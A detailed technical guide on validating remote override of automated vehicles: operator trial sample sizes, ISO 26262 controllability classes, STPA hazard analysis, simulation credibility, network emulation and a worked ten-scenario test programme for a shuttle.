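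*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter that analyses the federal data, put the count at five by late November 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over, which supports testing takeovers from a standstill in awkward places as well as on open road. The newsletter found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. This is unsurprising because neither company's remote staff normally drive, and it is not evidence about wrong answers. The school bus case would not appear in crash reports because there was no crash.

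No one can calculate how often remote operators make mistakes from the number of crashes alone, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out interventions that didn't.

Official crash classifications can also hide the operator's role. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), the US road safety agency's analysis of 1,493 crashes up to June 2025, sorts crashes of cars and other light vehicles by whether a safety driver was on board and whether the ADS was engaged, but has no category for a remote driver. All five Tesla reports that Motorhead counted listed the ADS as "verified engaged" although a person was driving, and in two of them the driver field did not mention a remote operator. Testers who use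 these data to find scenarios have to read the written descriptions, because the coded fields can be wrong about who was in control.

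## How many operators to test and what counts as a pass

Crash reports can't show how often operators make mistakes, so a manufacturer has to run a trial to find out. Suppose 20 operators each guide the shuttle around the parked van and all succeed. Even if one operator in ten would typically fail at this task, about one trial in eight would still have no failures. How much a trial proves depends on how many operators take part, who they are and what the testers count as success.

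### The controllability classes of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 grades hazards partly by the share of people who could avoid the harm after a malfunction. Weitzel (2013), a doctoral thesis on driver assistance, reproduces these classes from a 2009 draft of the standard. The classes help determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a rating from A to D that sets how strict the safety requirements for the electronics are. The last column gives the rating for the most severe harm in the most common driving situations.

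| Class | Description | Share who can usually avoid the harm | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

A manufacturer that can count on its remote operators to prevent harm may therefore use less demanding electronics, so it has a reason to claim a good class. But the draft refers to "drivers or other traffic participants", and it is unclear whether a remote operator is either. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) argues that the classes assume an attentive driver and cannot apply directly to vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5.

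That is right when nobody is watching the vehicle. A Waymo agent, for example, would usually learn of a brake fault only after the car had stopped or crashed. If the fault is in the connection, no operator can react. Testing operators would be pointless in either case, and the hazard belongs in C3 unless people near the vehicle can avoid the harm.

The classes make more sense when an operator is already steering. If the shuttle's steering starts to pull left, testers can measure how many operators keep it in its lane, and the result includes the effect of the delay. That result holds only for the fault, speed and connection quality tested, so the manufacturer has to state all three along with the class.

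The percentages suit rare malfunctions better than routine overrides. If a fleet's operators intervene 1,000 times a day and succeed 99% of the time, they fail ten times a day, even though 99% is enough for C1.

Shinde and colleagues propose a separate scale, T0 to T3, for how reliably the vehicle's own fallback brings it to a minimal risk condition in time. The scale measures the shuttle, not the operator, and they do not set numerical thresholds, but their reporting rule would also improve trials with people. They base the class on the lower confidence bound, the lowest success rate compatible with the data, and reject any claim that omits the sample size or the definition of failure. Under this rule, a manufacturer would report 20 successes out of 20 as "at least 86%, with 95% confidence" instead of "100%".

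### Where the rule of 20 comes from

The usual trial requires 20 out of 20 participants to succeed. It comes from RESPONSE 3, a European car industry project that delivered a code of practice for driver assistance systems in October 2006. The carmakers' association ACEA released a revised version, the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS*, in 2009. The first edition of ISO 26262 followed in 2011.

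The code offers three ways to prove controllability: a panel of experts, a test with "naive subjects" (ordinary drivers with no special knowledge of the system), or a recommendation from the development team. Its example for the driver test is 20 valid results without a failure, which support a success rate of 85%. The code treats this as sufficient for C2, although C2 starts at 90%.

It also assumes that a driver is in the car and is always responsible. The rule therefore applies to remote operators only by analogy, and nobody has shown that 85% is an acceptable success rate for remote overrides.

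A successor for automated driving, EUCAR's *CoP ADF* (2022), consists of yes-or-no questions for developers. One is whether they can sign off controllability based on customer trials, expert assessments or both, but *CoP ADF* does not specify how many participants a trial needs.

### What 20 successes prove

Let p be the true success rate, and suppose that testers choose n operators at random and test each of them once. The probability that all of them succeed is pⁿ. With a true rate of 85% and 20 operators, this is

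0.85²⁰ = 0.039.

A system with a success rate of 85% or less would therefore pass at most 3.9% of the time. This is below the usual limit of 5%, so a perfect result supports a rate above 85% at 95% confidence. The 95% describes how well the trial screens out inadequate systems, not the probability that the rate is above 85%.

The smallest number of operators needed to support a rate above p₀ without a failure is

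n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p₀.

For 85% this gives 18.4, so 19 operators are enough. Forster, Naujoks and Keinath (2021) point this out in *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* and suggest that ISO arrived at 20 by using a two-tailed test, which looks for deviations in both directions. But such a test normally leaves only 2.5% for each direction, which would require 23 successes, so ISO may simply have chosen 20 as a round number.

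If the trial allows up to k failures, testers add up the probabilities of 0 to k failures at the rate p₀ and need the sum to be at most 0.05. For one failure and a rate of 90%, 46 operators are enough:

0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 0.048.

With 45 operators the sum is 0.052, which is just too high. The table gives the smallest samples that Forster and colleagues calculated.

| Success rate to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
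|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A manufacturer that wants to claim C2 by its actual definition therefore needs 29 successes out of 29, or 45 out of 46. For C1 it needs 299 out of 299, which is more operators than many companies employ. Forster and colleagues consider trials of more than 100 people impossible in practice and recommend expert assessment instead. Experts can find flaws in an operator station, but their agreement does not establish that 99% of operators would succeed. If safety depends on such a rate, it would be better to redesign the vehicle so that one operator's mistake does no harm.

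#### Good systems often fail small trials

A trial with 20 operators also rejects many good systems. If the true success rate is 95%, all 20 succeed only 36% of the time. Forster and colleagues suggest 59 participants as a reasonable size, because up to four may fail without ruling out a rate above 85%. A system with a true rate of 95% passes this trial about 83% of the time.

Adding operators after a failed trial gives a weak system a second chance to pass. Suppose 19 of 20 operators succeed, and the manufacturer tests ten more, who all succeed. The total of 29 out of 30 looks like a pass in the table, but allowing this extension raises the probability that a system with a true success rate of 85% will pass from 3.9% to 6.6%. Forster and colleagues advise against adding participants this way. Repeating the whole trial is worse, because in ten attempts the same system has about a one in three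 chance of at least one perfect result. The approval authority should therefore receive the plan before the first run and the results of every trial, including any the manufacturer abandoned.

A rule that about 85% of participants must pass may support only a much lower pass rate in the wider population. Under driver distraction guidelines from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, 21 of 24 participants (87.5%) must meet the limits for how long they look away from the road. That result supports concluding only that at least about 71% of drivers in general would meet them.

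### Why 20 runs are not 20 people

If four operators each pass the van five times and all 20 runs succeed, the company can't claim the same result as a trial with 20 people. The calculation multiplies the probabilities together, which is valid only if the results are independent. An operator who has understood the "path refused" message once will probably understand it again, and one who misreads it may do so every time.

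In the extreme case, 15% of operators always fail and the rest always succeed. The chance that four randomly chosen operators all succeed, and the system passes the trial, is then 0.85⁴, or 52%, instead of 3.9%. That 52% stays the same however many runs each operator drives.

Real operators are less consistent than that. A common approximation for the number of independent results is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

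where N is the total number of runs, m the number of runs per person, and ρ the correlation between runs by the same person. With 20 runs, five per person and a correlation of 0.5, the trial is worth about seven independent results. The correlation is unknown before the trial, so the safe rule is to count each person once.

Testers can still use many runs per operator to measure how often each operator makes mistakes, as long as they report the results person by person. An operator who makes one mistake in 50 overrides will probably pass a single run, but could make several mistakes a week at work. For a service with a few dozen operators, that error rate may matter more than the share of people who can do the task at all.

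If 20 operators all use one shuttle on one street over one good connection, the trial can't show how often overrides succeed across a city, because only the operators varied.

### Whom to test

The population of interest is the people who will operate the vehicles remotely. Colley and colleagues tested their roadworks interfaces on 23 people with an average age of 24, who had no experience of remote control and played video games for about 13 hours a week. They chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized difference between interfaces, which is reasonable for a design study. But the result does not show what share of professional operators would succeed, and neither the participants nor the sample size was chosen to measure that.

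Using professional operators does not automatically make the test stricter. If a company sends its 20 best, it learns little about how a recruit would perform on a first night shift. EUCAR recommends a sample that takes account of age, gender and previous experience. For remote operators, experience with the station being tested probably matters most, followed by the time of day. The company should choose operators at random from its staff list and include some who are newly qualified.

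Small companies can conclude more from the same number of tests, because they can test a large share of their staff. If a company has 40 operators, draws 20 at random and all succeed, it can be 95% confident that at most four of the 40 are unable to do the task. At least 90% of its operators can therefore do it, compared with 86% if the 20 had been drawn from a very large population. This calculation assumes that each operator either can or can't do the task, and it doesn't cover anyone the company hires later.

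Testers should assess tired operators separately. If the 20 participants include five at the end of a night shift and all five succeed, the result only shows a success rate above 55% for tired operators. To show 85%, the company needs to test at least 19 tired operators, even if they all succeed. The same people can take part both rested and tired, with half starting in each condition, but testers should analyse the two conditions separately and not count 20 people as 40.

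#### Practice and forewarning

Participants who expect a fault do better than operators who are surprised by one during routine work. The drivers in George and colleagues' steering experiment, for example, knew that the automation could fail. If a forewarned operator reacts one second sooner at 30 km/h, the shuttle stops 8.3 metres earlier, which may be enough to turn a failure into a pass.

Testers can reduce the problem by placing the fault in an hour of routine work and counting only each operator's first encounter with it. Participants should know that unexpected events may occur, but not which ones or when. Operators who share a control centre talk to one another, so those tested late in a week-long trial may already have heard about the cyclist behind the van. Testers therefore need several equally difficult versions of the event.

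Normal training should not count as unfair practice. If every operator learns to recognise a refused path before starting work, participants should learn this before the test. They should not rehearse the exact test scenario the day before, unless the company's staff also rehearse it every day.

### What remote drivers in Las Vegas learned with experience

*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) examines how trained remote drivers improve with practice. It uses data from 24,221.5 km that 14 drivers aged 23 to 31 drove for Vay on public roads in Las Vegas between August 2023 and October 2024. They drove a converted Kia on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph (56 km/h), in daylight and almost always in dry weather. The car had a safety driver in some sessions and was empty in others. Vay supported the study,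 and two of the three researchers worked there.

Before driving alone, the drivers took theory classes and practised on private ground, where they got used to the delay and the car's minimal risk manoeuvre. They then drove on public roads with a safety driver. All had held a driving licence for at least three years.

The researchers counted harsh events, such as braking harder than 2.5 m/s², accelerating faster than 2.0 m/s² and cornering at more than 2.9 m/s². They also counted jerk above 0.9 m/s³ and measured the distance covered per minute.

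Harsh events became less frequent over roughly the first 600 km, then slightly more frequent between 800 and 1,000 km. Average speed rose mainly during the first 300 km and levelled off after about 400 km, at 21 to 25 km/h. At that speed, 600 km takes 24 to 29 hours of driving. With only 14 drivers the uncertainty is large, but the pattern is a good reason to record each participant's experience and not use experienced operators' results to represent new ones.

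None of these measures shows whether a driver was safe. Hard braking is correct if a child runs into the road, and average speed depends on traffic lights. The system also recorded data only once per second, which is too slow to catch a jolt that lasts a tenth of a second.

#### Does training for a particular area help?

Hans and colleagues also compared three kinds of preparation. The first group had only general training, the second studied the service area's roads section by section, and the third practised typical scenarios from the area.

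| Comparison | Result | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Section-by-section training and scenario training | Hard braking averaged 2.89 m/s² with the first and 3.08 m/s² with the second | Drivers with more than 500 km of experience covered 77% of the distance in the first group and 9% in the second |
| Any training for the area and general training only | One sharp left steering event every 110 km with area training and every 19 km without | The first group drove on 9 km of streets, the second in an area with 1,767 km |

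Hans and colleagues conclude that training for the area has notable advantages. They acknowledge that experience could explain part of the braking result, and that traffic and road design could have affected the comparison with untrained drivers. These problems are serious. The drivers with area training covered about 1,833 km on 9 km of streets, equivalent to driving every street about 200 times, so they would have known each bend even without the training.

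Some figures also contradict each other. The average sharp right steering event measured 2.14 m/s² in one group and 2.16 in another, but only events above 2.9 m/s² should have counted. The same two numbers appear as the averages for acceleration, so they may have ended up in the wrong place.

Knowing the area plausibly helps, because a driver who expects a difficult junction can slow down early. To test this, a company could randomly assign recruits to the two kinds of training, then have everyone drive the same unfamiliar streets.

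#### What BSI Flex 1887 covers

BSI Flex 1887 is a British guide to the human side of remote operation. According to Hans and colleagues, its first version, from May 2023, called for operators to become familiar with different vehicle states and the conditions of their operational design domain in a realistic training environment. Hans and colleagues see a lack of research on whether such training works in real traffic.

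The second version, BSI's *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (2025), covers people who monitor a vehicle, assist it or take over the driving. BSI limits it to development testing and advanced trials before early deployment, so companies already running a commercial service are outside its stated scope.

The guide covers how to select, train and assess operators and maintain their competence (BSI also includes workstation design). Maintaining competence matters because a trial's result goes out of date. Operators who rarely have to take over may lose the skill, and a software update can change what a familiar message means. The company should therefore repeat at least part of the trial after a major update and retest operators who return from a long absence.

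### Defining success before the trial

Testers need to define success precisely enough that two people judging the same recording would reach the same verdict. For the maneuver around the van, success could mean that the shuttle touches nothing, keeps the agreed distance from the van and the cyclist, stays within its acceleration limits, and is back in its lane before the ADS resumes normal driving.

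If the test uses a soft dummy, the definition of a pass also has to exclude late reactions that avoid a collision only by luck. For example, if the shuttle needs 13 metres to stop, an operator who presses the button when the dummy is 12 metres away has reacted too late, even if the dummy moves aside. Recording the time of the command shows whether the operator was late or the equipment was slow.

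If a trial has several criteria, those essential for safety should count together, so that an operator who fails any one of them counts as a failure. An operator who keeps perfectly to the lane but hits the van has not succeeded. Forster and colleagues suggest treating each criterion as its own test. With 45 participants, two could fail each criterion and the interface would still pass. This is reasonable for checking whether people understand five different messages, but it is too lenient for safety. With five criteria and two different people failing each, the interface would pass even though ten of the 45 had failed something.

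The plan must also state which runs are invalid. If a test dummy's motor breaks before the run starts, the operator can repeat the run. If the station's software crashes and freezes the video, the system under test has failed, but the operator has not. Without such a rule, testers may look for reasons to discard a run only when the result is bad. The plan also needs a rule for operators who succeed by chance. An operator who approves the right path while believing that the shuttle is parked should fail the criterion for understanding. Testers can check understanding by pausing the run and asking the operator what the shuttle is doing.

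### Fixed limits or comparison with a driver in the vehicle

A fixed limit, such as 29 successes out of 29, is easy to apply and lets an authority compare manufacturers. But its meaning depends on how hard the scenario is. Almost anyone can stop for a van that is visible from 80 metres away, while even an excellent driver may hit a dummy that appears 5 metres ahead. A manufacturer that designs its own scenarios can therefore make a fixed limit as easy or as hard to meet as it likes.

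Comparing remote operators with drivers in the vehicle shows how hard the task is. If only 80% of drivers in the vehicle succeed, a 78% success rate from the control centre may be mostly due to the difficulty of the scenario, whereas even 90% looks poor if all the drivers in the vehicle succeed easily. Hans and colleagues excluded conventional driving from their data, so their study can't show whether Vay's drivers braked harshly more often than someone in the car would have.

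The comparison needs more people, though. Failing to find a significant difference does not prove that two groups are equally good, because a small trial can miss a large difference. Testers instead have to choose the largest loss d that they would accept and show that the real loss is smaller. If both groups have the same success rate p, an approximate number of people per group is

n = 6.2 × 2p(1 − p) / d².

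This gives an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the loss is smaller than d. If both groups succeed 95% of the time, ruling out a loss of 10 percentage points takes about 59 people per group, and ruling out a loss of 5 points takes about 235 per group.

A test needs fewer operators if it measures distances instead of counting successes. Suppose each person drives the route once in the vehicle and once remotely, in random order, and testers compare how close the vehicle comes to the van. If the difference between the two runs varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, about 25 people are enough to rule out an average loss of 5 centimetres of clearance. However, the average can be acceptable even if one operator hits the van.

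An unacceptable result for a remote operator should also count as a fail even if drivers in the vehicle do no better. If those drivers hit the dummy in three runs out of 20, the vehicle was going too fast for the scenario, whoever was driving. A sensible trial therefore sets fixed limits for collisions, leaving the lane and failing to stop. It tests drivers in the vehicle first to check that the scenario is neither trivial nor impossible. Braking comfort, smooth steering and the time taken to pass the van have no obvious absolute limit, so for these it is better to compare remote operators with drivers in the vehicle.

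## Building the test programme, from hazard list to report

A test programme has to connect every hazard to a test and every test to a limit. Khastgir (2021), in *STPA Systems Approach to Scenario Generation*, does this by identifying the hazards, creating test scenarios for them, and then setting pass criteria for those scenarios. Testers who start from the scenarios tend to choose whatever is easy to set up on a track. The example below is again the shuttle behind the parked van. The example follows the EU rules, so the operator may stop the shuttle or approve a path but may not steer.

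### Finding dangerous commands with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed, treats safety as a matter of control. A fault tree is good at finding broken parts. STPA can also find accidents in which every part works as designed, for example when an operator approves a path just as the automated driving system (ADS) replaces it with another. The European Commission's regulation names STPA as one suitable method of hazard analysis but does not require it. The method has four steps:

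1. List the losses to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that can lead to them, such as leaving the lane.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who sends commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, given in the wrong situation, given too early or too late, or ended too soon or too late.
4. Look for the causes of each dangerous case.

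*Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2021) applies these steps to a car that an operator drives remotely with a wheel and pedals. It describes each situation by five conditions, such as whether the road is slippery and where other traffic is, which gives 64 possible combinations. For the brake command alone, it identifies 17 dangerous cases, including not braking for an obstacle and braking too hard with a vehicle close behind.

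They then looked for reasons an operator might not brake for an obstacle and found 27. Three concerned the network. Others included dirt on the lens, video compression that hid the obstacle, and an operator who had recently switched to a different vehicle. They identified delay only when they asked why an operator might brake too late, which is a good reason to work through all four questions even when the answers seem to overlap.

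Other researchers have used STPA on remote operation. *Hazard Analysis of Action Loops for Automated Vehicle Remote Operation* (Kamaraj, Domeyer and Lee) considers the added difficulty of several operators managing several vehicles, and *Human-Factor focused Application of STPA to Remotely driven Vehicles* (Hans, Radlak and Adamy, 2024) concentrates on human factors. The shuttle's manufacturer can't simply copy Hoffmann and Diermeyer's list, because it covers an operator who drives a vehicle with no ADS that could refuse a command. But the four questions work just as well for the commands that the EU rules allow.

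| Question | Stop command | Approval of a path around the van |
|---|---|---|
| What if it is missing? | A passenger's coat is caught in the door, and the shuttle drives on | The shuttle waits behind the van with its rear end on a tram crossing |
| What if the operator gives it in the wrong situation? | The shuttle stops in the oncoming lane | The shuttle sets off while a cyclist is riding past |
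| What if it comes too early or too late? | Braking starts a second late, and the shuttle travels another 8.3 metres | The approval arrives after the gap in traffic has closed |
| What if it ends too soon or lasts too long? | The operator lets go of the button, and the shuttle releases its brakes before it has stopped | The approval is still valid a minute later, and the shuttle uses it in different traffic |

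The operator approves with a click, so the last question applies to how long the resulting permission lasts. If it lasts too long, the shuttle may set off in traffic the operator never saw. If it expires while the shuttle is beside the van, the shuttle may stop in the oncoming lane. Permission to set off should therefore expire within seconds, but permission to finish a pass already begun should not expire.

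To turn a cell of the table into a test, testers need to know what would cause the hazard in it. The shuttle sets off towards the cyclist only if the operator approves the path and the ADS fails to reject it. Testers can script the wrong approval and cover the sensor that would have detected the cyclist. Because the hazard is the shuttle setting off, it passes only if it stays where it is. Finding out whether operators notice the mistake requires a separate test with real operators.

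#### Combinations that the four questions can miss

Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, used STPA on a driverless quarry vehicle that a worker can take over by remote control. They found 15 dangerous cases in the handover. In one, the fleet's server commands the vehicle to switch to remote control when nobody has requested it, and the vehicle moves with nobody controlling it. They warn that STPA examines one command at a time, so it cannot find accidents that result only from a combination of commands or a chain of failures.

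Analysts can include a fault in the situation they describe, such as "the operator approves the path while a sensor is covered", but they have to think of it themselves. None of the five conditions that Hoffmann and Diermeyer used was a fault. For the shuttle, analysts should therefore analyse each dangerous command a second time with a fault already present.

Baumgart and Punnekkat also recommend checking whether the machines' states are consistent with each other. In Kerbl and colleagues' software, the station has three states and the vehicle has two, which makes six pairs. Testers can try to produce each pair that should never occur, such as a station in teleoperation mode connected to an idle vehicle.

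Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Six commands, eight faults, three speeds and three connection qualities give 432 combinations. A common shortcut is to test every pair of values at least once, for example every command with every fault, which takes at least 48 runs. This misses accidents that need three particular values together, so testers should add the three-way combinations that the analysis shows to be dangerous. Berger (2024), in a guide to STPA from the Finnish research centre VTT, uses a risk priority number to pick out the most critical results. The EU regulation suggests minimum thresholds for test coverage but does not set any.

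### Where to run each test

| Environment | What is real | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Often only the driving software | Thousands of timings, including ones that end in a crash | Effects missing from the model, such as an unexpected patch of ice |
| Simulator with operators | The operators and their station | Whether people understand a refusal or notice old video | How they act with real passengers on board |
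| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | The vehicle's computers and the station | The effect of a message lost at an exact moment | Tyre grip, radio reception |
| Test track | The whole vehicle | Stopping distance, jerk, faults during a manoeuvre | A busy mobile network, unpredictable road users |
| Public road | Everything | Network coverage, routine overrides, how other drivers react | Dangerous faults, which testers may not cause there |

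It makes sense to start testing in the cheapest environment and take the worst cases to the next one. Every environment should use the same operator station, because otherwise a difference between two results may come from the screens. Kerbl and colleagues show that this is feasible with station software that works with a simulated vehicle, a model car and a full-sized one. They built it for research and left out cyber security, so a manufacturer would need its own version.

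#### A rig with an emulated network

In a hardware-in-the-loop rig, the vehicle's final computers run their final software, but a simulation supplies the sensor signals and responds to the steering and brake commands. To check remote override, testers connect the operator station to these computers through a network emulator, which can delay, drop or reorder messages.

The rig's main advantage is exact timing. Passing the van takes six seconds, so if testers cut the connection 20 milliseconds later in each run, they need 300 runs to cover the whole pass. At 30 seconds per run, the rig finishes in two and a half hours. On a track, at perhaps five minutes per run, the same series would take 25 hours.

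The emulator also has to lose messages in bursts, as real mobile networks do. In a simple model, the connection switches between a good state, in which every message arrives, and a bad state, in which none does. Let p be the chance that the connection turns bad at any message and r the chance that it recovers. Then

share of messages lost = p / (p + r), and average length of a burst = 1 / r messages.

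Suppose the station sends 50 messages a second, and testers want to lose 1% of them in bursts that last half a second on average. This requires r = 0.04 and p ≈ 0.0004. A burst then begins about every 50 seconds, and more than a third of bursts last over half a second, so a vehicle designed to stop after half a second without contact would stop every two or three minutes. If the emulator instead dropped 1% of messages independently at random, the vehicle would pass without ever facing a half-second gap. Replaying a network recording from the actual route is better still.

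The emulator sits between computers, so it leaves out the radio modem, which may stall when it switches from one mast to another. Testers can record any such stall only by driving the route.

#### When a simulation counts as evidence

The EU regulation accepts simulation only if the manufacturer demonstrates its credibility. It lists five properties to assess: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer documents all this in a simulation handbook. The evidence includes:

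- checks for programming errors and estimates of numerical error;
- a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to find the ones that matter most;
- a comparison with real measurements, against thresholds set in advance;
- an estimate of the remaining uncertainty, with a safety margin to match.

For the shuttle, a sensitivity analysis would quickly show that the brakes' response time matters. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds adds 1.7 metres to the stopping distance from 30 km/h, so testers have to measure it on the real vehicle rather than take it from a data sheet. They should also subtract the simulation's largest known error from the safety margin it predicts. If the simulation predicts that an oncoming car stays 6 metres away, but its predictions have been wrong by up to 4 metres on the track, testers should count on only 2 metres.

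The regulation's examples of models to validate cover the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings, but not the network or the operator. A manufacturer could follow them and still use a simulated operator who always answers correctly after two seconds. For override tests, the handbook should therefore also include comparisons of simulated delays with recordings from the route, and of the simulated operator with real ones. Simulations with random elements must be able to repeat a run exactly. Otherwise, engineers may be unable to reproduce and study a collision that appears once in 10,000 runs.

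Even a credible simulation cannot replace the physical tests in Part 3 of Annex III, and an approval cannot rest on simulation alone. Ciuffo and colleagues add that the authority should approve the simulation tools before the manufacturer uses them for verification. A manufacturer that seeks that approval afterwards may have to repeat the work.

### The programme for the shuttle

The programme uses four EU limits as reference values. With standing or unbelted passengers, acceleration is limited to 2.4 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³, unless specific traffic rules apply or an emergency justifies more. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle should brake at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure. When it moves clear afterwards, its speed is limited to 6 km/h, without exception.

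The jerk limit lengthens the stop. If the brakes build up and release smoothly, the stopping distance from speed v with deceleration a and jerk j is

v² / 2a + va / 2j.

From 30 km/h, at the passenger limits, this gives 14.5 + 2.0 = 16.5 metres. If half a second passes between the operator's click and the first braking, the total is 20.6 metres.

The regulation's emergency exception allows much harsher braking than a normal stop. For vehicles with standing passengers, its formula for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists assumes braking at 6 m/s², reached within 0.12 seconds. This is a jerk of 50 m/s³, ten times the normal limit, so the normal stop and the emergency stop need separate tests.

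In the table, "EU" marks a limit from the regulation. All other limits are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

| No. | Starting state | Command | Fault | Main measures | Pass criterion | Test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 km/h, straight road | Normal stop | None | Time from click to braking, stopping distance, acceleration, jerk | At most 2.4 m/s² and 5 m/s³ (EU); braking within 0.5 s; stop within 21 m | Track |
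| 2 | 30 km/h, straight road | Emergency stop | 300 ms of extra command delay | Time from click to braking, stopping distance | Braking within 0.8 s; stop within 14 m | Track, no passengers |
| 3 | Standing behind the van, oncoming lane clear | Approve path | None | Distance from the van, time in the oncoming lane, acceleration, jerk | At most 2.4 m/s² and 5 m/s³ (EU); at least 50 cm from the van; back in lane within 30 s | Track, then public road |
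| 4 | Standing behind the van, dummy cyclist approaching | Approve path | Side sensor covered | Any movement, time until the refusal appears | No movement; refusal on screen within 0.5 s | Track |
| 5 | Halfway past the van at 15 km/h | Path already approved | Front sensor disconnected | Speed after the fault, final position, distance from an oncoming car | At most 4 m/s² (EU, more after a severe failure); stop only in own lane; car at least 20 m away | Simulation, then track |
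| 6 | Braking from 30 km/h in a minimal risk manoeuvre | New route | Speed sensor reports a standstill | Deceleration, stopping distance, movement after the stop | At most 4 m/s² (EU, more after a severe failure); braking continues to a standstill; no restart | Rig, then track |
| 7 | Standing behind the van | Approve path | Connection fails 50 ms after the click and returns after 5 s | Age of the command on arrival, any movement | Shuttle sets off within 2 s of the click or not at all | Rig, then track |
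| 8 | 30 km/h, straight road | Deactivate the ADS | None | Time without a controller, deceleration, lateral deviation | Never without a controller; stays in lane; any minimal risk manoeuvre at most 4 m/s² (EU, more after a severe failure) | Track, safety driver on board |
| 9 | Standing in a junction after a minimal risk manoeuvre | Move clear at low speed | Video freezes as a dummy pedestrian steps out | Speed, distance from the dummy | At most 6 km/h (EU); stop at least 50 cm from the dummy | Track |
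| 10 | 30 km/h, passenger reports smoke | Operator decides | Video frozen | Time until the warning, command sent, operator's answers during a pause | Old picture marked within 0.5 s; enough operators stop the right shuttle and know when it has stopped | Simulator with operators |

In the last scenario, the company has to calculate what counts as "enough" before the trial, because it depends on the success rate the company wants to support. The idea of covering the sensor in scenario 4 comes from the European Commission's rules for valet parking, which include a covered-sensor test without an override.

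Seven of the ten scenarios combine a command with a fault or a poor connection. Testers should first run the command and the fault separately, so that they can tell which part to fix if the combined test fails. If the shuttle fails scenario 4, for example, they need to know whether it also misses the cyclist with a clean sensor, and whether it detects the cover when nobody sends a command.

#### One test written out in full

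A row in a table is too brief for another team to repeat the test. ISO 34505, a standard for turning scenarios into test cases, requires each case to have an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform and expected results, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. For scenario 5, the objective is to check that a sensor failure does not leave the shuttle standing in the oncoming lane. The platform is a real shuttle on an empty track, with a simulated oncoming car fed into its sensors. The steps could be:

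1. Load the shuttle with the weight of its passengers, inflate the tyres as the manufacturer recommends, and record every software version.
2. Set the simulated car to approach at 50 km/h. When the shuttle enters the oncoming lane, the car should be 120 metres from the point where the shuttle will return to its own lane.
3. Run the pass three times without a fault.
4. Have the operator approve the path again, and disconnect the front sensor three seconds after the shuttle enters the oncoming lane.
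5. Keep recording until the shuttle has stood still for ten seconds.
6. Repeat with the failure at the moments that were most dangerous in the simulation.

The shuttle is expected to finish the pass and stop in its own lane. At a steady 15 km/h, it leaves the oncoming lane after six seconds, with the car still 37 metres from the return point. But a cautious ADS might slow the shuttle after losing a sensor. If the speed drops to 8 km/h halfway through the pass, the second half takes 5.6 seconds instead of three. By then the car has covered 119.8 metres, and the 37-metre gap is almost gone. Slowing down can therefore cause a head-on collision here, even if it would be sensible on an empty road, so the table lists the speed after the fault as a measure.

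The same thing could happen without a fault. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) lists a speed limit that depends on the distance to nearby objects among the possible safety functions on the vehicle. Such a limit alone might slow a shuttle that passes half a metre from a van. Scenario 3 therefore needs some runs with the simulated car as well.

### Clocks and instruments

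The log required by the EU regulation can't show whether the shuttle responded in time, because it records times only to the second. Suppose the shuttle begins its minimal risk manoeuvre 300 milliseconds after the operator requests a stop. If the request arrives at 12:00:00.2, both entries read 12:00:00 and the delay appears to be zero, but if it arrives at 12:00:00.8, the entries are a second apart. A logged difference of one second could mean a delay of anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds, even before counting the permitted clock error of one second.

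The log also need not record some events that matter for an override. It must include the operator's inputs, but not whether the ADS accepted or refused them. It must record when the shuttle crosses into another lane only if an emergency, a collision, an aborted lane change or a trigger of the crash recorder follows within 30 seconds. If the shuttle passes the van uneventfully, the log may therefore not show when it entered the oncoming lane.

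Testers need a timestamp at every stage, accurate to a few milliseconds. For a stop command, an invented set of readings might look like this:

| Event | Time after the click |
|---|---|
| The station sends the command | 20 ms |
| The shuttle receives it | 90 ms |
| The ADS accepts it | 120 ms |
| Brake pressure rises | 220 ms |
| The shuttle begins to slow down | 300 ms |
| The station shows the confirmation | 480 ms |

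If the shuttle later takes 500 milliseconds to slow down, the table shows where the extra 200 came from. It also shows that for 180 milliseconds the shuttle is already braking but the operator has no confirmation and may press the button again.

The station and the shuttle are too far apart for a cable, so their clocks have to be synchronised another way. Computers usually set their clocks over a network by assuming that a message takes half the round-trip time each way. If the delay is 100 milliseconds one way and 300 the other, this puts the clocks 100 milliseconds apart, a third of the 300-millisecond delay that testers want to measure. A satellite receiver at each end avoids this error by setting both clocks from the same satellites. In a tunnel or a car park, the shuttle can lose the satellite signal, and its clock then runs uncorrected. An ordinary quartz clock that is off by 20 parts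 per million drifts 72 milliseconds in an hour, so testers should compare the clocks before and after each series of runs.

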